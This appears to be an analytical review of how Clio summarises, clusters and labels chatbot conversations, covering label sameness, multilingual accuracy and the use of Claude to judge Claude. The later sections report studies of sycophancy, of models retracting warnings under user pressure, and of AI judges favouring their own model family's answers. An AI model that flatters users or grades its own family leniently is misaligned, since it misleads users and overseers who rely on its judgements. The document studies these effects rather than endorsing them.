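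*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper's similarity scores lack a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts have a typical similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt typically reach 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, which *Artificial Hivemind* treated as convergence.

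Some repetition remained after this correction. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

Labels may sound alike partly because of the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful and safe assistant. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites several studies in which this training narrowed the range of a model's output, and argues that advanced prompting does not make the output more creative. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity. This disagreement matters for Clio, which relies mainly on a prompt to avoid similar names.

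None of these experiments tested cluster labels. A labeller receives different summaries each time, which should make its labels more varied than 50 answers to one question. The studies suggest that replacing the labeller with another model would add some variety, but less than having different people write the labels.

### When wording decides the group

Because Clio embeds the summaries, their phrasing can affect which conversations end up together. As a simplification, suppose that each embedding is the sum of a part for the topic, *t*, and a part for the wording, *w*. The squared distance between conversations *i* and *j* is then

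‖(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ) + (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)‖².

An opening phrase that every summary shares adds the same amount to each *w*, so it cancels out when summaries are compared, but phrases that vary do not. The squared distance between two summaries is ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖² if they differ only in wording and ‖*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ‖² if they differ only in topic. If the wording difference is larger, k-means will tend to group the summaries by phrase. The same can happen at higher levels of the hierarchy, where Clio embeds the labeller's names and descriptions to decide which clusters to consider together.

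Language models can word the same idea in many different ways. In *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026), three small open models labelled 13,210 bug reports and feature requests from 30 software projects, without a list of labels to choose from. They produced 14,960 different labels, 63% of which were used for only one report. On average, the three models together gave each report about eight labels, but two or more models chose the same label only 2.5 times per report.

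Removing labels that only one model had used for only one report left 6,172. Grouping these by the similarity of their embeddings produced 529 groups, with a median of eight labels each. One group contained "enhancement", "improvement", "suggestion" and "proposal". Only 22 groups had a single label, so most labels had at least one near-synonym by this measure.

The number of groups depended on how similar two labels had to be to share a group. A looser setting gave 165 groups and put "regression" together with "image processing". A stricter one gave 1,036 and separated "documentation" from "docs". Johnston and colleagues used the same embedding model as Clio in 2024, so Clio may also have separated synonyms and joined different ideas. But Clio's summaries are whole sentences, which give the embedding model more information than one or two words.

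Two of the researchers then judged that 254 of the 529 representative labels, or 48%, lacked descriptive value. The rejected labels were mostly names of particular tools, languages and operating systems, such as "redis", "java" and "windows", rather than vague terms. The researchers wanted a list that any software project could use, so they preferred "database" to "redis". Clio's ban on proper nouns involves a similar trade-off. It protects privacy and makes summaries easier to group, but it removes some of the words that best tell two groups apart.

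### One topic in two places, two topics in one

Suppose 600 people ask a chatbot to make an angry email more polite. The summariser describes 200 of the requests as rewriting an email, 200 as giving feedback on tone and 200 as handling a conflict at work. If these become three clusters, each will rank below a cluster of 400 requests for recipes, even though more people asked for help with an email. The labeller may then put the three clusters in separate categories for writing, feedback and careers, in which case the hierarchy won't reunite them.

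Clio's test on invented conversations included a split of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues had created one category for book discussions and literary analysis, and Clio divided most of it between "analyze literary works and assist with literature-related tasks" and "analyze complex global issues in politics, culture, and society". Some of the books may have been about politics, so the split is not necessarily due to wording.

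The same run also grouped different topics together. It put geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", even though it had a category for global politics, which contained many of the book discussions. Tamkin and colleagues say the technology category is not "monosemantic", meaning that it doesn't represent a single idea, but they don't explain how the questions got there. The summaries or cluster names may have used "explain" for these questions and "analyze" for the books, and the verb may have affected the grouping more than the subject did. The "and" in the category's name also suggests that the labeller was trying to cover two unrelated sets of clusters.

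A count for a category that combines political questions with requests for technical help is hard to interpret. If political questions rose from 500 to 1,000 while requests for technical help fell from 1,500 to 1,000, the total would stay at 2,000 and the analyst would see no change.

In *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025) review work on classifying scientific papers and conclude that language models perform more consistently with broad fields than with fine distinctions. Requiring more specific labels could therefore replace vague names with wrong ones.

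### Showing the labeller what to avoid

Clio's main way to keep labels distinct is to show the labeller summaries from nearby clusters and instruct it to distinguish the groups. "Write cover letters" would be an accurate name for a cluster about cover letters for nurses. But if the nearby summaries are about cover letters for teachers, the instruction should lead the labeller to choose "Write cover letters for nursing jobs".

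The labeller is given summaries from neighbouring clusters but not those clusters' names, and the 50 closest summaries may all come from one or two clusters, so a more distant cluster could still receive nearly the same name. The renaming prompt for the higher categories contains no contrasting examples, which may be one reason the top-level names in the WildChat examples are vaguer than those at the bottom.

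Tamkin and colleagues do not report a comparison of cluster names written with and without the neighbouring summaries. Their raters did not test whether a name would also fit a neighbouring cluster.

The closest experimental evidence comes from image recognition. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) had models describe what individual neurons (small computing units inside a neural network) respond to. A model that saw only the images with the strongest responses could be misled by other things those images had in common. For example, it might give the label "cat" to a neuron that responded to cartons, because cats often sit in them. When the researchers added similar images that produced a weak response, such as cats without cartons, the labels became more specific and better at telling neurons apart.

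They also tried a mathematical form of contrast, which subtracts from an image's embedding the part it shares with its contrasting image:

*v* = *z*⁺ − γ⟨*z*⁺, *z*⁻⟩*z*⁻.

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the embeddings of the two images, scaled to length 1. ⟨*z*⁺, *z*⁻⟩ measures their overlap, and γ runs from 0 (no contrast) to 1 (full contrast). Bouanani and colleagues warn that a high γ can also remove part of what the neuron responds to. A labeller could overdo the contrast in a similar way. If only ten of the 50 sampled summaries were about nurses, "Write cover letters for nursing jobs" would separate the cluster from its neighbours but misdescribe most of it. Clio's rule that the name must reflect most of the summaries should limit this.

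Distinctive words offer another kind of contrast. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, took 15,000 papers from each of four fields, aimed for about 100 clusters per field, and had OpenAI models name them. The full prompt included a cluster's three commonest journals, the titles of three highly cited papers and 12 key terms. The terms were those with the highest TF-IDF score, which in its usual form is

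*f* × log(*N*/*d*),

where *f* is how often the term occurs in the cluster, *N* is the number of clusters and *d* is the number of clusters that contain the term. A word found in every cluster scores zero, so the arithmetic makes the comparison before the labeller starts.

The key terms had the most influence on the names. The researchers counted a name as vague if its embedding was closer to another cluster's description than to its own cluster's. GPT-4 averaged at most 0.25 vague names per run with the full prompt, but between 2.25 and 6.4, depending on the field, with only the paper titles. No model averaged more than one exact duplicate per run.

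Asking for a more specific name did not always help. One cluster of cancer papers was mainly about heart problems, but its most cited papers were not. Given only the titles, the model named it "Epigenetic Cancer Therapy". The software rejected that as vague, and the model replaced it with "Targeted Epigenetic Oncology", which still left out the heart. Given all the inputs, the model named it "Onco-Cardiology". Clio could calculate key terms from its summaries, but they would not include any distinctive words that the summariser had left out.

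### Measuring how alike the labels are

The formula that Davey and colleagues applied to answers can also be used to calculate the average similarity of a list of labels. A simpler version divides the number of distinct words that two labels share by the total number of distinct words in the pair. For the questions about philosophy and graphics processors, this gives 0.06 for the cluster names, 0.17 for the categories above them and 1 at the top, where the names are identical.

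The average similarity over all pairs of labels can hide duplicates. Among 1,000 labels there are 499,500 pairs. If every label had one exact duplicate and all other pairs had a similarity of 0.3, the average would be only 0.3007. Also measuring each label's similarity to its closest match would reveal the duplicates, because in this example it would be 1 for every label.

The scores also need a baseline, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue about scores for answers to prompts. Ten-word imperatives about chatbot use will resemble one another whoever writes them, so a good comparison would be names that people wrote for the same clusters under the same rules. A low score doesn't prove that the labels are good. Some of the smallest models that Davey and colleagues tested appeared diverse in certain languages because their answers were incoherent.

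The other useful measure is the share of conversations that a reader can assign to the right cluster using only the clusters' labels. Murray and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 clusters per field. Annotators saw a cluster's prominent papers and journals and chose among four labels, three of which belonged to other clusters in the same field. They did this once with the names written by GPT-4 and once with lists of the 12 key terms.

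| Field | Correct with model-written names | Correct with lists of key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Cancer research | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 82% | 94% |

Overall, the annotators matched 83% of the model-written names and 86.5% of the lists, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the names quicker to use. With the lists, they mostly looked for words that also appeared in the titles.

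Guessing would give 25%. If readers know the answer for a share *s* of the items and guess the rest, then

*s* = (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1),

where *a* is the share they get right and *k* is the number of options. On that assumption, the annotators recognised about 77% of the model-written names.

The test was easier than it could have been because the wrong labels came from random clusters rather than the most similar ones. The annotators were also the paper's authors, and they saw the same titles and journals that GPT-4 had used to write the names. Even so, when two of them matched the same 50 plant biology names, they chose the same label for only 38.

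A stricter test for a tool like Clio would draw conversations at random and ask a reader to pick the right label for each, with the labels of the nearest clusters as the wrong answers. If two of four labels fitted a conversation equally well, the reader would be right only half the time. The reader should also see the conversation rather than just its summary, because the summary might contain the same stock phrase as the label and reveal the answer.

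## What is lost when conversations are in other languages or from other cultures?

Many analysts could not check a label against a conversation in Georgian or Japanese because they could not read it. Clio's summariser reads each conversation in its original language, but the prompt requires an answer in English, so every later step works with English text.

When all summaries are written in one language, requests for the same recipe in Turkish and in Portuguese can end up in one cluster, and the analyst can count them together. But the summariser then also has to translate, using at most two sentences and no proper nouns.

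### A letter to a care manager

The following conversation, summary and labels are invented. A woman in Osaka writes to Claude in the local dialect. Japan's public long-term care insurance grades how much care an old person needs, and the assessors have put her mother at level 2. The daughter thinks it should be level 3. She wants a letter in suitably honorific Japanese to the care manager, who arranges her mother's services. She adds that her brother in Tokyo is, of course, terribly busy. Her mother won't go to a day centre because of *sekentei*, roughly how the family looks to other people.

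A summary that followed Clio's rules might be "The user's overall request for the assistant is to write a polite letter asking for a reassessment of an elderly parent's care needs." This describes the request well, but "polite" is a weak translation of a level of formal Japanese. The summary omits the name of the insurance scheme because it is a proper noun, and the brother and *sekentei* because they were not part of the request. The dialect is lost even in the facet that records the language, since the prompt specifies "Arabic" and not "Tripolitanian Arabic". Tamkin and colleagues note that the summariser may misinterpret or miss slang and sarcasm.

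Summarising an English conversation also removes its tone and its references to specific institutions. However, an English-speaking analyst can often guess which programme "a public health insurance programme" stood for, and is much less likely to guess that "concern about appearances" stood for *sekentei*. That phrase is about the nearest short English equivalent, but it makes the mother sound vain.

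For the next step, embedding, Clio in 2024 used all-mpnet-base-v2, a free model that its publisher, the open-source project Sentence Transformers, tags as English. Its model card lists about 1.17 billion pairs of texts as training data, 62% of them from Reddit comments. In training, the model received one text from a pair and had to pick out the other from a set of random alternatives. Its measure of similarity therefore comes largely from what English speakers write online. It would probably place Japanese text badly, which is a practical reason to summarise in English first. It might do little better with the word "sekentei" if the summariser left it in an English summary.

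Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* describes embedding models trained on parallel texts in more than 50 languages, which could let a tool keep each summary in the user's language until the naming step. The choice of model would matter, because clustering depends on judging how similar two sentences are when neither translates the other. LaBSE, which covers 109 languages, is good at finding translations but less good at judging this kind of similarity.

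The letter from Osaka would probably be grouped with letters to insurers and public bodies, most of them not Japanese. "Draft formal letters about healthcare and benefits" would be a fair name for the cluster, and the category above it might cover writing in general. An analyst who wanted to know how families look after ageing parents might never open that category.

Minimum cluster sizes make this worse for languages with fewer conversations. Suppose 0.5% of the conversations in each language are about something specific to the place where people speak it. That is 1,000 out of 200,000 English conversations, enough for a cluster, but only ten out of 2,000 Georgian ones, which k-means will probably absorb into a broader group. The Georgian conversations that remain visible will mostly be those that resemble conversations in other languages.

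### Fifteen languages and one list of topics

Only the test on invented conversations in Clio's published validation has results by language. Tamkin and colleagues tested 15 languages, with about 1,300 ordinary conversations in each. Clio put from 92.7% (Georgian) to 95.4% (English) of the conversations in the right category.

The ranking doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language very closely. Ukrainian came second, at 95.2%, just ahead of Spanish, and Armenian did slightly better than Turkish. Chance could account for all of the variation. A standard check adds up how far each language lies from the average:

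χ² = Σ *n*ₗ(*a*ₗ − *ā*)² / (*ā*(1 − *ā*)),

where *a*ₗ is the accuracy for language *l*, *n*ₗ is the number of conversations in it and *ā* is the average accuracy. If all 15 languages were equally easy, the expected value would be 14. The published figures give about 15. This is only a rough check, because Clio assigned whole clusters to categories and the conversations were therefore not independent, but it gives no reason to think that Georgian did worse than English.

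The result is good evidence that Claude 3 Haiku, the summariser at the time, could report the general subject of a clear request written in any of these languages. But the test used the same list of topics for every language and barely covered anything specific to a culture. One of the narrower topics was the performance of the S&P 500, an index of American shares, compared with other indexes. A Georgian version of that conversation tests whether Clio can handle the language, but is hardly a test of the subjects Georgians ask about.

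Claude also wrote the conversations that Claude then summarised. Real users misspell words, write in dialect, switch languages in the middle of a sentence or type Hindi in Latin letters. If Claude's Georgian is a little unnatural but very clear, it may be easier for another Claude model to process than a Georgian's. The categories were also broad, so a summary of the letter from Osaka could keep only "care needs" and still count as correct under a category for health.

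Tamkin and colleagues don't break down the concerning conversations by language, so their figures can't show whether Clio softens threats or insults more in some languages than in others. That breakdown would be useful because the chatbots missed most of the hateful comments in Bengali. Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili were not among the 15 languages.

### Evidence from speeches and other texts

The study of European Parliament debates used real speeches to compare languages. Cunningham and colleagues had each model summarise every debate in English twice, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the Parliament's official English translation. They sorted the languages into four levels by the number of Wikipedia articles in each, a rough guide to how much of the language was in the models' training data. They then compared what the summary reported of each speech with the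 speech in its original language.

Speakers of lower-resource languages were represented less well in the summaries. The researchers had expected the official translations to remove the gap, but it remained. Summarising each speech separately before combining the results did not evidently help the Claude models either, except Haiku 4.5 with medium-resource languages. Clio's similar design may therefore offer little protection. The effect of language was consistently smaller than the effect of speaking order. For speeches in the middle of a debate, the language effect was undetectable in the two smallest models, which represented those speeches very poorly in any language.

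Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the official translations had already lost some of the content, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. The measurement could be another cause. The researchers used a multilingual embedding model to score both English and Latvian speeches against English text. If that model gives even a perfect translation from Latvian a lower score, Latvian speakers will seem to lose out whichever transcript the summariser receives. The researchers acknowledge that such models have limits in low-resource languages and that they had few speeches in those languages. Scoring the official translations directly against the originals would help, because the summariser could not have caused any shortfall in those scores.

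Other recent work suggests that large models can stay accurate in a language with few speakers even when they don't write it fluently. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Another model scored the texts from 1 to 5. In Upper Sorbian, the large models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness to the data but 3.53 for fluency. Smaller models were less faithful.

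Clio works from the user's language into English. A reader can tell that a model is struggling with Upper Sorbian when it writes the language clumsily, but a summariser that misunderstands a message in Upper Sorbian will still describe it in fluent English, which makes the error harder to notice.

The choice of model can matter more than whether it specialises in the language. In tests centred on Arabic, *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found unfaithful content in 1% of the output from ALLaM and 15.67% from Jais-70B, although both were designed with Arabic in mind. Clio's 2024 results by language are therefore a weak guide to any summariser that has since replaced Claude 3 Haiku. Automatic checks for unfaithful content could help. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) reports that training a checker on English examples was enough for the languages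 it tested, but it could test only those that already had suitable benchmarks. It calls for more benchmarks in low-resource languages.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o treat people differently according to age, gender and background, in English and Dutch. They took 70 short texts that gave arguments for and against granting a request, such as for a loan or a visa. They changed only the personal details, had the models summarise the texts, and masked words that revealed who the person was. They then asked a model to approve or refuse each request based on the masked summary. If the summaries had favoured one group, its approval rate should have been higher.

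Almost no differences appeared in either language. The only exception was for age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, which Huijzer and Chen think may be a chance result of making so many comparisons. The differences were clear when the models decided directly from the full texts. On the ten requests where the answer was not nearly certain, GPT-4o's average probability of approval in Dutch was 19 percentage points higher for African-American applicants than for European-American ones.

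This is reassuring about summaries of what a user wants, but less so about facets that require the model to judge the user. However, the texts were the same for every group, and the Dutch versions were translations. Before translating, the researchers replaced American references with neutral ones, so "Boston suburb" became "Suburban area". The experiment therefore tested whether models summarise the same words fairly for different people. Someone from another culture may use different words or want something that the original texts don't mention.

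Fixed categories can also hide such differences. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories. The shares in those categories, plus the 1% of people who expressed no hope, add up to 100%, allowing for rounding. Either the nine categories cover the hopes of people in all 159 countries, or Claude put unusual hopes into whichever category fitted best.

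One category, "Financial independence", includes both passive income and economic security. It would fit someone who wants to retire at 40, or someone who wants a steady income to pay for a brother's schooling and a grandmother's medicine. "Independence" is an odd word for the second person's goal, which is to support people who depend on them. Both people are invented to show how a category name could hide a difference, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

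### Do Japanese speakers ask more about elder care?

In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare about 2.3 million conversations by language. They reported that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than usual to discuss elder care, based on a cluster named "Research and develop solutions for aging populations and elderly care".

Their measure was a language's share of the cluster divided by its share of the whole sample. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

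P(cluster | language) / P(cluster),

or how much more often conversations in that language land in the cluster than conversations in general. If 6% of all conversations were in Japanese but 15% of the cluster was, the ratio would be 2.5.

To land in the cluster, a conversation has to be about elder care and Clio has to put it there. Let *u* be the share of a language's conversations that are about elder care, and *s* the share of those that Clio puts in this particular cluster. Ignoring conversations that are there by mistake, the comparison between Japanese and English is

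(*u*_J / *u*_E) × (*s*_J / *s*_E).

The first ratio reflects a difference in use, and the tool creates the second. Suppose elder care is the subject of 1% of conversations in both languages. If the English summaries mention nursing-home fees or dementia, k-means may spread them over several specific clusters and leave only 40% in the general one. If the Japanese summaries are vaguer because they omit the names of local services, 80% might end up in the general cluster. Japanese speakers would then seem twice as interested in elder care as English speakers. Tamkin and colleagues warn in a footnote that other clusters may cover the same behaviour but contain a different mix of languages.

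The labeller is an unlikely source of this error. Its published prompt includes English summaries but not the original language of each conversation, so it can't mention ageing because a user wrote in Japanese. The summariser could make this error because it reads the original conversation.

The labeller's wording affects how readers interpret the finding. "Research and develop solutions" sounds like coursework, policy papers and business plans, whereas "elder care" may suggest families looking after their parents. The woman in Osaka would probably not be in this cluster.

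Tamkin and colleagues sampled individual replies for this comparison, so a conversation with 20 replies was up to 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. If Japanese conversations about ageing tend to be long, the sample would over-represent them.

A real difference in use is still plausible, since Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world. But few people will check a result that fits what they already believe about a country. The comparison is also between languages rather than countries, because Clio does not support analysis by geography. A conversation in Chinese could come from Taipei, Singapore or Vancouver.

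A more direct way to measure interest in elder care would be to have a classifier answer the same yes-or-no question about every conversation, in line with Anthropic's advice to use classifiers for prevalence. Fluent readers would have to check the classifier's accuracy in each language. If it caught 95% of the relevant conversations in English but 76% in Japanese, interest would appear a fifth lower in Japanese even if it were equal. Sampling whole conversations instead of replies would avoid giving long conversations extra weight, and counting accounts would show whether a few heavy users had produced the result.

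Translation could isolate the effect of language. Researchers with access to the data could have people translate a few hundred English conversations about elder care into Japanese, and as many Japanese ones into English, then run the originals and the translations through Clio. If 40% of the English conversations landed in the cluster before translation and 80% afterwards, Clio would be treating the same requests differently. If the share stayed at 40% for the English conversations and 80% for the Japanese ones after translation, language would not be the cause, and the researchers would have to look at what the two groups were asking. The translators would need to keep the dialect, sarcasm and names of local services as far as they could, because a tidy translation would remove some of the difficulties the test is meant to measure.

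## What happens when a model describes the conduct of models?

A labeller can identify a conversation's topic, such as elder care, just from what the two sides wrote, but to judge whether Claude was sycophantic, the labeller must also consider how Claude should have replied. Suppose a user has stopped speaking to their brother and asks whether that is fair, and Claude says it is. That may be good advice if the brother stole from them, but it may be sycophantic if he forgot a birthday. Other words for conduct need a standard too. A labeller who writes "warmth" is assuming a normal level of friendliness, and will write "pushback" only if a reply seems to go beyond a routine correction.

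A narrower question leaves the labelling model less to judge. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o decided only whether a reply suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 replies, while the annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time. But a reply that doesn't suggest wrongdoing is sycophantic only if the person did do something wrong, and the label doesn't show whether they did.

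In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) stated in advance which position a model should keep, and gave 60 models from 13 companies the same scripted messages from a user who kept pressing them. In one scene, a student who plans to drop out of the last semester of nursing school to run an online shop asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" The models gave way in 83% of runs, mostly by taking back their warnings rather than endorsing the plan. Parikh counts taking back a warning as giving way but adds that a reasonable person might do the same. Unless a facet spells out a standard like this, Clio's summariser and labeller have to rely on whatever they learned in training.

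When Claude labels the conduct of Claude models, similar training has shaped both the conduct and the labels. Claude may therefore leave out conduct that it treats as normal, judge its own model family too favourably, or sort conduct using its developer's concepts.

### Habits that may go unmentioned

Claude has distinctive habits. In Parikh's first set of scenes, Anthropic's models kept their position while naming the user's feelings in 77% of runs, compared with 41% for all the models. They also more often warned of consequences (63% against 38%) and offered an alternative (63% against 45%). If Claude treats naming a feeling as the normal way to answer an upset person, it may never mention the habit when asked a question like "What was notable about the assistant's behaviour?" An analyst would then miss one of the main differences between Claude and other chatbots.

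Parikh's labels show no sign of this. Six models, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, labelled every transcript, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The company behind a model accounted for 59% of the variation in how often models named feelings, compared with about 16% when Parikh shuffled the company names. Without the two Claude labellers, the figure was 57%. The labels also had a correlation of 0.71 with the results of a simple search for empathetic phrases. On 50 transcripts that people had also labelled, Parikh found no sign that the labelling models made different errors for different companies, though a sample that small could reveal only a large bias.

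However, these labellers worked from a list that told them to look for empathy, which is an easier test than an open question. Parikh also had three models read 40 transcripts without the list, and the passages the models marked covered 90 of the 97 codes that Parikh had written for the same transcripts. This is evidence against a severe blind spot, but the transcripts came from a collection spanning 13 companies. In Anthropic's studies, Claude reads only conversations with Claude, so it sees no examples of other chatbots behaving differently. A direct test would give the same Claude conversations to Claude and to another company's model, ask both an open question about the assistant's conduct, and count how often each mentioned that the assistant named feelings.

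### Does a model favour its own family?

Most of the evidence on favouritism comes from experiments in which models judge answers to questions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that in the simplest of these experiments, a model may give its own answers high marks because they are good. Newer experiments therefore try to control for the quality of the answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks with objective criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. They calculated how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, and compared the judge's own answers with those from other families:

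*R* = *O*(*J*, *J*) / average of *O*(*J*, *G*),

where *O*(*J*, *G*) is the share of model *G*'s failures that judge *J* marks as successes, and the average covers models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. For programming, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Sonnet overlooked 5% of other families' failures, it would overlook about 9% of its own. Better programmers may make subtler mistakes, but Sonnet's ratio stayed above 1 when Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard to judge.

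For answers to medical questions, the two Claude models had ratios of 0.93 and 0.90, so they showed no favouritism towards themselves. The reference there was a majority vote of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, which probably made any favouritism look smaller. Across all the judges, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy. Labels such as "warm" or "dismissive" are also judgements about communication, which is a reason for caution about them.

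Another approach is to have different judges score the same answers, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did with four families of open models in *Who Judges Matters*. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges, and the difference remained after controlling for blind human ratings of quality. No judge scored its own text, so the preference was for other models in the judge's family. This matters for usage studies, where the labeller and the chatbot may be different versions of Claude. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but that average included each judge's rankings of its own answers.

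Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The judges in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues could predict text from their own model family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof of causation, and Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link between self-preference and predictability.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook poor judgement for favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at recognising the right answer, whoever wrote it. They therefore took questions on which the judge had given the worse answer and replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. The self-preference that remains is

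Δ = *P*(judge votes for its own bad answer) − *P*(judge votes for the other model's bad answer).

Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. But on a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

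*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when judges followed fixed marking criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 scored the two sets almost equally. The study used one model per family, so the result may not apply to other models, and Pombal and colleagues did find favouritism under fixed criteria.

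So some self-preference appears to be real, but it is smaller than early studies suggested and depends on the model and the task. It may also be weaker in usage studies, because Pombal and colleagues found it most severe when a judge had to choose between two answers, whereas a facet is applied to one conversation at a time.

Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name even minor faults in Claude's conduct. Claude could still favour its own family by judging other models more harshly. For example, it might call 30% of Claude's replies overconfident but 40% of another chatbot's equally confident replies, even if both figures were too high. Researchers can't detect this bias from Claude conversations alone, because they contain no other chatbot's replies to compare.

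### The developer's own words

Anthropic has also used its privacy-preserving system to study which values Claude expresses in real conversations. One of the questions behind the study was "Did all our training actually work?" Using Claude to answer it could be circular, because the training may also have taught Claude which words to use to describe its own behaviour.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to show "intellectual humility". A user asks about a dose of medicine, and the chatbot tells them to check with a pharmacist. A labelling model from the same developer might label this answer "intellectual humility", while the user might call it "passing the buck". Both descriptions are defensible, but if the labelling model chose the developer's term every time, the resulting list of values would look like proof that the training had worked.

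There is less evidence for this effect than for self-preference. Terms that Anthropic quotes from its own clusters, such as "uncritical sycophancy" and "overconfidence", name faults that developers try to train out of chatbots, but researchers outside the companies use the same words. Parikh had a model devise its own categories from the 40 transcripts with no description of the study, and it arrived at 15 of Parikh's 17. This shows that a model's concepts can closely match a researcher's, but not that they match those of chatbot users who have never read about AI. Researchers could test this by having such users describe the same replies in their own words and comparing the resulting categories with the model's.

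### Warm replies and happy users

The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, one of the three outside groups in Anthropic's pilot, studied how people feel while using Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. According to Anthropic, which published a summary while the lab was still completing its own account, the early results link four pairs:

| Claude's conduct | The user's reaction |
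|---|---|
| Warm | More positive |
| Refusing or disagreeing | Pushing back |
| Eccentric | More intellectually engaged |
| Simply helping | Seemingly satisfied |

All four links are plausible, but Claude supplied the labels in both columns from the same conversations. Clio's 2024 accuracy tests did not cover either kind of label, and the summary gives no figures for the strength of the links.

The labelling could create a link in several ways. Suppose a user asks for a packing list, gets a cheerful reply and leaves. The conversation contains almost no evidence of the user's mood, but if the facet requires an answer, Claude may infer from the cheerful reply that the user was happy. The meanings of the words can also contribute, since repeating a request is "pushing back" after a refusal but may only be "clarifying" after a misunderstanding.

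A general impression of the conversation can affect both labels too. Imagine that Claude scores its own warmth and the user's happiness, and that each score combines the true value, the general impression and some unrelated noise. If the true values have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the scores is

*r* = (ρ + *s*²) / (1 + *s*² + *n*²),

where *s*² is the variance due to the shared impression and *n*² is the variance due to the noise. If *s*² and *n*² are both 0.5 and warmth has no connection with happiness at all, the scores will still have a correlation of 0.25. With a true correlation of 0.2, the measured one will be 0.35. If all the error were unrelated noise instead, the measured correlation would be only 0.1, so labelling errors can hide a link as well as inflate one.

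As with any systematic bias, a larger sample does not help. With 250,000 conversations, a false correlation of 0.25 would look extremely certain.

The lab also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were correlated much as they were in a separate study of everyday internet browsing. This could be because people experience chatbots much as they experience the rest of the web. It could also be because Claude has learned from human writing that absorbed people tend to enjoy themselves, and reproduced that pattern when it had little evidence of how a particular user felt.

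The link between eccentricity and intellectual engagement deserves particular caution because of a study of conversations with a robot. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, had five models from OpenAI and Anthropic rate 25 conversations between older adults and a talking robot, and the adults rated their own experience. The models' ratings of enjoyment correlated with the adults' at 0.46 to 0.72. The correlations for comfort were negative for every model, from −0.44 to −0.67. Seven adults had found the conversation both enjoyable and strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable.

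In a live trial, two people discussed consciousness and souls with a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both gave the conversation the maximum score for strangeness, while Claude gave it the minimum. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that Claude mistook philosophical questions for comfortable engagement. A model summarising a conversation could similarly describe a user as "intellectually engaged" when an eccentric reply had unsettled them. The evidence is limited because the trial had only four participants and the main result depends on a single question whose scale the researchers had to reverse.

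Researchers could test for a false link by taking public conversations, rewriting the assistant's replies in a cooler tone, and having Claude label the user's mood again with the user's messages unchanged. If many labels changed, Claude would be inferring the user's mood partly from the assistant's tone. Some changes would be reasonable, because "Great, thanks" sounds sarcastic after a refusal. Using separate labellers for each side of the conversation would also help, though a reply like "I'm glad that cheered you up" reveals the user's mood to a labeller who sees only the assistant's side.

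People can also check the labels. For an earlier study, Anthropic compared Claude's labels of whether Claude had pushed back with human raters' labels, using conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback.

It is better still to measure the user's reaction outside the conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), models labelled 13 behaviours in conversations, such as validating the user's feelings, and human annotators checked the classifiers. The outcome was the preferences participants reported about discussing personal issues with AI or with people. A model could still wrongly label a chatbot as supportive because the user seemed happy, but it could not change the reported preferences.

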